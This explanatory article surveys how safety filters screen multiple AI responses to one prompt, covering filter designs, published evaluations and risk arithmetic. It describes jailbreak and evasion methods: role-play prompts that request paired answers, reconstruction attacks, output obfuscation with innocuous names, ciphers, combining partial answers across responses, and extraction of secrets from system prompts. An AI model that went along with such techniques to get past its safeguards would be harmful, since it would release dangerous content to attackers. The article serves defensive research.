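# Screening several AI responses to one question: defences against adversarial prompts that exploit more than one answer

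## What does it mean to screen several responses to one question?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can give many different answers to the same question. Companies that run these models usually add safety filters, most of which check one answer at a time. Screening several responses means deciding what to release when one question has produced more than one answer and the person asking may want something harmful. That person might need only one bad answer out of twenty, or two answers that look harmless separately but are harmful when combined.

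A *response set* is all the responses that one question produces and that one party could receive. The set depends on the party. A programmer who requests four drafts from a model receives four responses, but if the programmer's application shows its users only the best draft, each user receives one. No established literature covers the screening of response sets, so most of the evidence comes from related problems. The term "multi-response adversarial prompt", for an input that exploits a response set, is not established either.

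### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to the model. The model writes its response in *tokens*, pieces of text roughly four characters long. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives an example of how a model draws its next token. Tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The top-P setting, here 0.5, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.5, which leaves only A and B. A second setting, temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable token. At temperature 1 the odds stay at three to two, so A is drawn 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the usual formula squares the weights first,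 giving 0.09 against 0.04, so A is drawn about 69% of the time. Each later token depends on the text before it, so two runs that differ at the first word can end differently, one in a refusal and the other in a full answer.

Temperature 0 always takes the most probable token, but Google Cloud warns that responses can still vary a little. Fixing the random seed (the number from which the software starts its random draws) gets only a "best effort" at the same response. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and top-P, along with a related setting, top-K. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three, so callers can't use them to reduce variation. Google advises developers who want steadier output to write explicit rules into the model's standing instructions. A defender therefore learns very little from checking a prompt's response once, because the next response may be different.

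### Adversarial prompts and safety filters

An *adversarial prompt*, also called a jailbreak, is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. These prompts became popular soon after ChatGPT's release. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, which averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. In an *adaptive attack*, an attacker who knows the defence designs or tunes the prompt against it, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

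Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. A *safety filter* is separate software that checks the prompt, the response or both, and allows or blocks the text. The filter described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* is fairly typical. It covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, it scores the probability and the severity of harm from the response, both between 0 and 1, and sorts the scores into four levels from negligible to high. The customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. In Google's sample of a blocked response, the dangerous-content category has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium).

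When the filter blocks a response, it clears the text but gives the model no feedback, so a second response to the same prompt is as likely to be blocked as the first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, although Google Cloud keeps separate, fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it passes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

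### Where several responses come from

The simplest source of several responses is a list returned by an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive results. Some APIs let the caller ask for several candidates at once. The setting is `candidateCount` in Google's API and `n` in Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface. Google Cloud charges for the output of every candidate but for the prompt only once, so a list is cheaper than the same number of separate requests. A list is also the easiest case to defend, at least in principle, because the provider has every response before sending any of them, unless the service streams text as the model writes it.

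Responses are harder to screen when a user dislikes an answer, or gets a refusal, and asks the service to regenerate it. The service draws again from the same prompt, but the user already has the first response and may have copied it. The set of responses grows one at a time and has no natural end. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes a similar process for programmers, in which each stored response has an identifier and later requests can refer back to it to form chains or forks. A fork whose branches carry the same question amounts to regeneration. To take the earlier answers into account, the provider needs a *stateful monitor*, a check that remembers earlier requests or responses and uses them to judge new ones.

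One output can also contain several answers. The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2023, from which Shen and colleagues took their title, asked the chatbot to play a character supposedly free of all rules. Many versions asked for two answers to every question, one in the chatbot's ordinary manner and one in character. The ordinary answer might be a polite refusal, followed directly by the material the attacker wanted. A crude check that searched for an apology would find one in the refusal and count the attack as a failure.

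Later researchers wrote the case into their scoring rules. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, tested a defence that improves a model's standing instructions over repeated rounds of simulated attack. One of their test sets paired 75 jailbreak prompts with five harmful requests, for 375 samples, and another model, GPT-4o, judged from each output whether the attack had worked. Its instructions were to answer "Yes" if any one of several roles in an output provided a solution to the harmful question. This rule is right for an attacker who will read the whole output and keep the useful half. But its task was easier than a live filter's, because it scored experiments after the fact and was shown the harmful question in plain words, whereas a filter on a running service sees the question in whatever disguise the attacker has given it.

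The last source of multiple responses is the use of several models or *agents* (programs that use a model to carry out a task in steps). An application can put one question to three models and show the replies side by side, and a user can do the same with three browser tabs. If different companies run the models, each company's filter can check only its own model's reply, and only the user has all the replies. It's hard to see where a joint check could run in that case.

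All four differ from an ordinary conversation with many turns, where each request includes the conversation history, so the third reply answers a different input from the first. The responses in a candidate list all come from the same input, and the model writes each without access to the others. (The two-answer output is an exception, since the model writes the second answer with the first already in its context.) A series of different questions is a separate problem. In a *decomposition attack*, someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. Because the task is split across prompts, a check on prompts has some chance of detecting the attack, whereas a response set may have only one prompt to check. These distinctions aren't sharp. An attacker who regenerates ten times will often reword the question a little each time, and whether that still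 counts as one question is partly a matter of judgement.

### Judging one response, judging the set

A *single-response filter* is a function g(x, r) of the prompt x and one response r that returns 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". It may ignore the prompt, and it does not take the other responses as input. A *joint screener* is a function G(x, r₁, …, rₖ) whose decision depends on all k responses together.

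The reason to build G is that it can return 1 for a set of responses even when g returns 0 for each of them. Runningg g on each response and raising an alarm if any of them fails can look like joint screening. But this method computes max g(x, rᵢ) over the set, so it must pass every set whose members each pass.

Whether a joint screener is needed depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a single harmful response, the relevant measure is the *any-response risk*, the chance that at least one released response in the set is harmful by itself. Researchers usually report a closely related measure, the *attack success rate at k* (ASR@k), which is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves when allowed up to k attempts or responses. A perfect single-response filter would reduce the any-response risk to zero, so a joint screener could help here only because real filters are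 imperfect.

The other goal is *combined harm*, which the set of responses makes possible although no single response does. Even a perfect g would not prevent it, because g screens each response separately and would correctly pass them all.

### What to do with the verdict

A filter or screener only produces verdicts. The *release rule* determines what the system does with them, and it has three basic forms: block the whole set, remove some responses and release the rest, or return one chosen response.

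In an invented example, a company's assistant can read customer records but must not reveal anyone's home address. An attacker asks for four versions of a short story about a named customer. The first response refuses. The second mentions the customer's street but not the house number or town. The third contains the full address. The fourth gives the house number and town but not the street. A filter that scores each response separately and blocks at 0.5 gives them scores of 0.02, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.30, so it flags only the third.

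If the system blocks the whole set, the attacker gets nothing. If it removes only the flagged responses, it returns the first, second and fourth, and the attacker pieces the address together from the second and fourth. If it returns one response, the result depends on how it chooses. It returns the refusal if it picks the response with the lowest score, but half the address if it picks the most helpful response that passed.

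Now suppose the filter mistakenly scores the third response at 0.45. Even blocking the whole set then releases all four responses, because none of them triggers the filter, and removing only flagged responses has the same result. Returning the lowest-scoring response still yields the refusal, but returning the most helpful one probably reveals the full address, since that response answers the request best.

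| Release rule | Filter flags response 3 | Filter misses response 3 | Joint screener detects response 3 and the pair 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the whole set | Nothing released | All four released | Nothing released |
| Remove some | 1, 2 and 4 released; address recoverable | All four released | 1 released, with either 2 or 4 |
| Return one, lowest harm score | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
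| Return one, most helpful that passed | Half the address | Probably the full address | Half the address |

False alarms affect honest users differently under each rule. Suppose someone asks for four recipes and the filter wrongly flags one. If the system removes only the flagged response, the user loses one recipe. If it blocks the whole set, the user loses all four, and each extra candidate makes a wrongful block more likely. If it returns only one response, the user loses little unless the flagged recipe was the best of them. Blocking the whole set does have an advantage when more than one response is harmful. If two of the four stories had contained the full address, detecting either would have stopped both.

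Returning one response, the apparently safe choice in the table, prevents an attacker from combining separate candidates within a single request, but not across requests. An attacker who gets the street today can ask again tomorrow and get the house number and the town.

### What commercial services document

Google's and Microsoft's published interfaces both follow the second rule, removal, with a separate verdict for each response. In Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* reference, every candidate has its own index, *finish reason* (a code for why the text ended) and safety ratings, at most one per harm category. A blocked candidate comes back with the finish reason `SAFETY` and no text. In the address example, the caller would get a list of four entries with no text in the third. The fields for the reply as a whole, such as a timestamp, token counts and feedback on the prompt, don't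 include a safety rating for the set.

The one documented way to lose the entire list is for a check on the prompt to find a violation, in which case the model produces no candidates. Google Cloud lists "jailbreak attempt" among the possible reasons. In an older reference for the Gemini API, Google promised callers either all the candidates they had requested or none, but "none" applied only when something was wrong with the prompt. A bad response affected only its own entry.

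Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own content filter. Its documentation from November 2025 gives the example of a request for three completions, at least one of which fails the filter. The request still succeeds, and the caller receives the other completions as usual. The failed ones carry the finish reason `content_filter`. If the prompt itself fails the filter, the request returns an error.

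Two other cases on Microsoft's list matter when judging a set of responses together. The first is streaming, where the service sends segments to the user as the model completes them and stops when the filter detects a problem, so the user receives part of a response before the rest exists. Microsoft documents this for requests with several completions too, whereas Google doesn't offer streaming with more than one candidate. In the second case, the filter is down or too slow, and Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and reports this in an error message. An application designed to hold back a set until every response had a verdict would have to check for that message itself.

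These documents describe what a caller receives. They don't rule out further checks behind the interface, and a developer can add a joint screener between the API and the application's users.

The two largest providers are moving away from returning several candidates per request. Google Cloud still lists `candidateCount` as a preview feature, but the migration checklist in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove it because Gemini 3 and later models don't support it. In the forum post *CandidateCount > 1 returns 400*, a developer had already reported that requesting two candidates worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned an error on every Gemini 3 model they tried. Since September 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. OpenAI still supports Chat Completions, with its `n` setting, but recommends the newer Responses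 API for all new projects, which returns one generation per request.

None of this stops anyone from collecting several responses. OpenAI tells developers who need multiple candidates to make separate requests, and a reply in another Google forum thread, *Massive Regression*, recommends sending the requests in parallel. A joint screener could read all the candidates in a single list before release, but with parallel requests the provider must first recognise which ones belong together.

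The records needed to screen responses together often exist already. OpenAI stores responses by default in its new interface, and in October 2026 Google began storing requests by default for new paid projects on its older interface, as it already did on the newer one. Customers can switch the storage off. Where requests are stored, a monitor still has to compare them with one another.

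## How do filters that judge one response work, and how well do they hold up?

Since 2023, researchers have built several kinds of single-response filter, which differ mostly in what they take as input and where their definition of harm comes from.

### From a yes-or-no question to trained guard models

The simplest design asks a second model whether a response is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) pastes each finished response into a fixed prompt that asks this question, and the second model answers yes or no. The second model can be another copy of the one that wrote the response. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a jailbreak aimed at the first model doesn't reach it unless the response repeats the jailbreak. The method needs no training data, and it has no threshold because the model's written answer is the verdict. It requires one extra model call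 per response.

The test was small, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 missed 2% of its own harmful responses and raised no false alarms. Llama 2 had the same miss rate but raised many more false alarms, especially when the question came before the response. In that order, it flagged 42% of its own harmless responses, including one about opening a spreadsheet, compared with 9% when the question came afterwards. It flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless responses even in the better order.

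Phute and colleagues concluded that the check reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but 50 examples are too few to establish that. A filter that catches all 50 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%, using the usual 95% upper bound. The attacks also targeted only the model writing the responses, not the filter. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024), which tested a similar defence, also found the earlier testing on attacked inputs too limited. In its own tests, self-checking held up better than dedicated moderation tools when attackers appended adversarial strings, although some attacks still got past it.

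A general-purpose model judges responses by its own notion of "harmful". A *guard model* is a language model trained specifically for filtering. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the definition of harm in the guard's input, which has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the AI, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that apply. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe.

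The Meta team took opening questions from an Anthropic dataset, generated compliant and refusing responses with Llama models, and had in-house experts label the pairs. The team trained the guard on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples. It sometimes removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to apply whatever list it received. Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters and can give a basic verdict in one token. The probability that this token is "unsafe" serves as a score, so the operator can choose the threshold.

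Many guards now work this way. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) lists three later versions of Llama Guard along with WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard, and describes some weaknesses they share. Because training rewards only the verdict token, a guard can rely on giveaway phrases. In one demonstration, the phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the request could reverse the result. The guards are also overconfident, which makes the threshold less useful, because a harmless response with a score of 0.99 will fail at almost any setting. The prompt also affects how they assess a response, so a harmful question can count against a harmless answer.

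Lek and colleagues' alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides words of the response and measures how well a model can restore them under each label. Its score is

s = log p(r | x, unsafe) − log p(r | x, safe),

and it flags the response when s is above 0. Every word of the response can then contribute to the verdict. After training on 40,000 examples, LLaDA-Guard had an average gap of 0.0875 between its confidence and its actual accuracy, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. The drawback is extra computation, because each verdict averages several rounds of hiding and restoring words under both labels.

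### Leaving the prompt out

A prompt that tricks one model may also trick the model checking it. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore withholds the prompt and divides the judgement of one response among several agents. The first analyses the intention behind the response. The second infers what question, without any jailbreak, could have produced it. The third judges the response valid or invalid, and the system replaces an invalid response with a fixed refusal. Each agent needs instructions and a worked example but no training, and the method has no numerical threshold. Checking a response takes at least three model generations, but a fairly small open model, LLaMA-2-13B, can produce them.

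Zeng and colleagues put 390 harmful questions into one kind of jailbreak prompt and collected five responses to each from GPT-3.5, for 1,950 in total. They then compared how many harmful responses got past each defence.

| Defence | Input to the filter | Harmful responses that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.74% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Response | 53.79% |
| LLM Self Defense | Response | 43.64% |
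| Llama Guard | Response | 29.44% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and response | 21.28% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | Response | 9.44% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Response | 7.95% |

LLM Self Defense let through more than three quarters of the harmful responses here, far from "virtually 0". Llama Guard did better with the prompt than without it, so withholding the prompt isn't always wise. The prompt gives a guard context but may also mislead it, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the guard. Most of AutoDefense's advantage seems to come from its step-by-step analysis, since a single agent following the same steps did nearly as well as three.

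The comparison used one fixed attack that was not tuned against AutoDefense. False alarms were also a problem with smaller agents. A three-agent system running on LLaMA-2-7B blocked 37.32% of harmless responses, and adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent reduced the rate to 6.80%.

The table gives percentages of responses, not questions. The 155 harmful responses that got past three agents could have come from as few as 31 of the 390 questions or as many as 155. The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can ask the same question five times.

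### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds its filters from a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training then generates both permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them as jailbreaks. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

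The team trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the prompt, and the other checks only the output. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The system can't undo a stop, so part of the training uses the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one.

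The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in the refusal rate on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 active participants, none of whom got answers to all ten forbidden questions with one strategy. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its record is weak evidence of how well a filter that users would tolerate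 would hold up.

In a more informative public demonstration in February 2025, one participant found a *universal jailbreak* within a week, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Successful participants used ciphers or had the model call dangerous substances by harmless names. The output classifier could not match these names to the substances because it had no access to the prompt.

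### Why the prompt and the response belong together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two attacks that exploit the gap between the classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the prompt scatters pieces of a harmful question across harmless-looking material, such as a long computer program. The prompt classifier doesn't block it because the question appears whole only when the model puts the pieces together. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the prompt tells the model to disguise its answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the model refers to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the response looks like cooking advice to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

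In both cases the harm comes from the prompt and response in combination. A system that blocks only when g₁(x) or g₂(r) returns 1 allows any exchange whose prompt and response each pass separately. Similarly, checking a set of responses one at a time misses harm that comes from the responses in combination.

Anthropic's solution is an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and then the response in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in its input. Anthropic didn't need a new kind of training for this, because its existing prompt classifier worked well in the new role. The company paid people to attack both designs and counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier,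 about half as many per query.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, but would yield two or fewer by chance roughly a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it replaced, so some of the improvement may come from size. However, the time attackers needed also suggests an improvement, since the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while the four against the older design took an average of 27 hours each.

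The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first screen all traffic with a classifier that needs less computation, and it passes about 10% of that traffic to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the model produces internally while writing, and converts that sum into a probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. The system also averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token doesn't block a response. About 5.5% of traffic goes to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's.

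| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design.

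Disguising an answer often makes it worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This loss of quality is not a dependable protection. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this attack evaded the deployed exchange classifier in 92–100% of trials on three Claude models, with less than 5% loss of capability.

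### Judging text as it streams

When a service streams its responses, a filter that waits for the end either delays the whole response or gives its verdict after the user has read the text. *FreoStream* (2026) describes an alternative in which a guard judges each new token given the prompt and the text so far, and stops the response at the first unsafe verdict. It attributes both false alarms and misses to the fact that the guard can't see the rest of the response. A sentence that starts by naming a poison may turn out to be first-aid advice, and a jailbroken response may begin innocently.

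One remedy is to forecast harm before it appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are, so that it can step in before a violation. Another is to judge the response at more natural stopping points. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the prompt and the response so far at the end of each sentence, and blocks when the probability of "unsafe" reaches a chosen threshold. The user receives each sentence only after it has passed, while the model writes the next one.

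SentGuard was trained on 62,000 full and partial conversations with safety labels. Many of the partial ones stop near the point where a response first becomes unsafe. On one benchmark, a guard trained only on full responses caught 53.87% of unsafe responses by the end of the first sentence, compared with 83.45% when it was also trained on partial ones.

SentGuard's guard model has 4 billion parameters and takes 36 milliseconds per check. The average test response had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, so pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Because SentGuard runs while the answering model writes, it adds only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

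Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41%. A harmless response counts as a false alarm if any of its checks wrongly flags it, so a long response has more chances to be blocked. The benchmarks also include many borderline cases, so the rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on live traffic. On complete responses, SentGuard was barely better than Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, so its advantage is mainly that it detects harm earlier. If it detects the harm only after the second sentence, the user has already received the first.

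The software that acts on a filter's decision can also fail. During Anthropic's test of its 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. A fault in the code that released responses had produced what looked like a universal jailbreak.

### Poor definitions and poor enforcement

A defence can let a harmful response through because its definition of harm doesn't cover the response, or because the system fails to enforce a good definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separated these causes by defining a response as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". That definition could not be wrong, so any failure was one of enforcement.

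Researchers first trained three small language models to avoid the word "purple". The models did so on every ordinary test question, but when the researchers appended adversarial strings, they avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training against such strings restored the avoidance rate to 100%, but new strings optimised against the retrained models reduced it to between 0% and 8.7%. Defences that rephrased the prompt, screened it for unnatural text or added examples of refusals also failed under adaptive attack, with success rates between 0% and 37.5%. A program that searches the finished response for "purple" enforces the rule perfectly.

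The models are old and the attackers had complete access to them, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment shows why filtering the output is attractive. The defender can apply a definition directly to it, without anticipating every prompt that could produce it.

For real harms, the difficulty lies in defining them. Kim and colleagues took a toxicity benchmark that counts a response as toxic when an automated tool scores it above 0.5, and used the same tool with the same cutoff as a filter. Measured toxicity fell to zero for all five models they examined. This result was guaranteed, so it doesn't show whether the tool recognises toxicity correctly.

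Another benchmark's classifier performed badly as a filter on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, rejecting 64.3% of a model's answers. A learned filter treats any response that scores above its threshold as harmful, so an attacker looks for harmful responses that score below it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many defences look strong because researchers tested them only on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were detectors, separate classifiers that block suspicious text. The adapted attacks got past three of the detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

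These detectors mainly look for *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The results are therefore better evidence about classifiers for incoming text than about filters for responses. The automated attacker also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas users of a commercial service might learn only whether it had blocked them.

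Still, the reason for the failures applies to learned filters in general. Many of the successful inputs did not look harmful, especially out of context, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the evidence supports that limited use.

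### Why an exact check for secrets held

One experiment seems to show the opposite. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a model three secrets, including an authentication token, in its standing instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them, improving its prompts over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Instructions to keep the secrets, special markers around user text and screening of incoming prompts all failed in under 300 rounds. The defence that lasted was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

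Checking whether a response contains a secret is much easier than checking whether it is harmful. The defender knows all three secrets in advance, so the filter can search the response for those strings without needing the prompt, a model of the user's intentions or a threshold. Persuasive wording can't change the result of a string comparison. Harmful advice can't be listed in the same way, because it can take any number of forms and the same words may be harmless in another context.

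The result of zero leaks is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers scored leaks by string matching, much as the filter blocked them. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in a simple code, the filter would have missed it and the researchers would not have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check that looks at meaning. That check would reintroduce the uncertainties of a learned filter, though the exact-match filter would still stop plain copies. String matching is a good way to keep a known password out of a response, but it doesn't ensure that the attacker won't learn the password some other way.

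### The assumption these filters share

These filters all judge each response independently of the others. Llama Guard and the exchange classifier can take earlier turns of a conversation into account, but not other candidate responses to the same request. A streaming guard accumulates evidence sentence by sentence within one response, then starts over with the next. The agents in AutoDefense discuss a single response, so adding agents doesn't give them more responses to compare.

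This assumption fails even for the exact check when the harm comes from combining responses. If an attacker gets half of a password in one response and the other half in another, neither response contains the complete string. Deep and colleagues also saw attackers learn about the secrets from changes in the model's refusals, without any response stating a secret. A filter would need to compare at least two responses to detect this.

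## How much does the risk grow when several responses are each judged alone?

A filter that judges responses one at a time can make a mistake on each one, so a set carries more risk than a single response. Suppose the system removes the responses that the filter flags and releases the rest. Let p be the chance that a response is harmful and passes the filter. If a model answers a particular adversarial prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and the filter misses 10% of harmful responses, then p is 1%.

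Each response has a chance of 1 − p of doing no harm. If the responses are independent, the chance that all k of them do no harm is (1 − p)^k, and the any-response risk is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1%, the risk is 9.6% for ten responses and 63% for 100. As long as the risk is small, it is roughly k times p for k responses. Halving the filter's miss rate therefore doesn't stop a patient attacker, who needs only about twice as many responses for the same chance of success.

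Blocking the whole set whenever the filter flags anything lowers the risk. In this example, ignoring false alarms, a response passes 91% of the time: 90% because it is harmless and 1% by mistake. All ten responses pass with probability 0.91^10 and are all harmless with probability 0.90^10. The difference, about 4%, is the chance that the system releases a set with something harmful in it. But an attacker who requests one response at a time loses only one response to each flag, so the risk over ten requests is 9.6% again. (If the system regenerates blocked responses until one passes, p rises slightly, to 1/91 or 1.1%.)

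### Some questions are much riskier than others

The formula needs the value of p for one particular question, but most tests report an average over many questions. If p varies between questions, using the average overstates the average risk, because extra responses to a question add no risk once a harmful one has passed. Suppose a filter passes every harmful response to one question in 100 and blocks every harmful response to the other 99. The average p is 1%, and the any-response risk averaged over the questions stays at 1% however many responses the attacker collects. Less extreme variation has the same effect to a smaller degree.

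Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured this effect in six models. They asked each model 100 harmful questions up to 80 times each, without disguising the questions or adding a filter. A judge model decided whether each response was harmful. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were harmful, then the percentage of questions with at least one harmful response.

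| Model | Single response | Any of 5 | Any of 15 | Any of 36 | Any of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.9 | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 look equally unsafe on a single response, but after 80 responses Vicuna has failed on nearly every question and GPT-3.5 on two thirds. Claude Sonnet 4's measured risk at 80 responses is 9%, whereas the formula gives 94% from its average single-response risk of 3.5%. Most of its harmful responses must therefore come from a few questions that it answers readily. Luo and Han suspect that some of the 100 questions do not violate newer safety policies.

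When results are pooled across questions, errors on the same question are correlated. A harmful response that passes is evidence that the model and filter handle that question, or that disguise, badly, so the next response is more likely to pass too. For one fixed prompt, it is reasonable to assume independence, since the model writes each candidate without access to the others.

Correlation also limits what a filter can gain by checking the same prompt repeatedly. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, had a model assess each incoming prompt 25 times and blocked the prompt if more than about a third of the verdicts were "dangerous". With Llama 3 8B as the assessor, this blocked 99.8% of 1,000 altered prompts that had jailbroken the same model, and only one of 250 normal prompts. Armstrong and colleagues expect the filter to make attacks by repeated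 sampling about 500 times harder, which would follow if its misses were random. However, the filter also passed two of 159 plainly worded harmful prompts, despite assessing each 25 times, and it offers no protection against those two if it passes them every time.

Average miss rates can therefore be a poor guide to which of two defences is safer. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded for 12 of the goals. Another stopped only 95.6%, but attempts succeeded for only ten goals. The formula would have given 18 and 99 goals. The second defence failed more often, but its failures were concentrated on a few goals, where further attempts gained the attacker little.

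### A model of questions that differ

A *beta distribution* describes how a quantity between 0 and 1 varies, using two numbers, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β). If p varies between questions according to Beta(0.1, 9.9), its average is 1%, as in the first example. But p is below 0.1% for about two thirds of questions and above 5% for about 6% of them.

The number of harmful responses in k independent attempts at a randomly chosen question then follows a *beta-binomial distribution*. After j attempts without a harmful response, the chance that the next attempt also produces none is

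(β + j) / (α + β + j).

Multiplying these chances for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1 gives the share of questions still unbroken after k attempts, and one minus that share is the any-response risk. For Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first factor is 9.9/10, or 99%. The hundredth is 108.9/109, or 99.9%, because a question that has survived 99 attempts is probably safe. The risk is about 7% at ten responses, 22% at 100 and 37% at 1,000. If every question had the same p, it would be 9.6%, 63% and nearly 100%.

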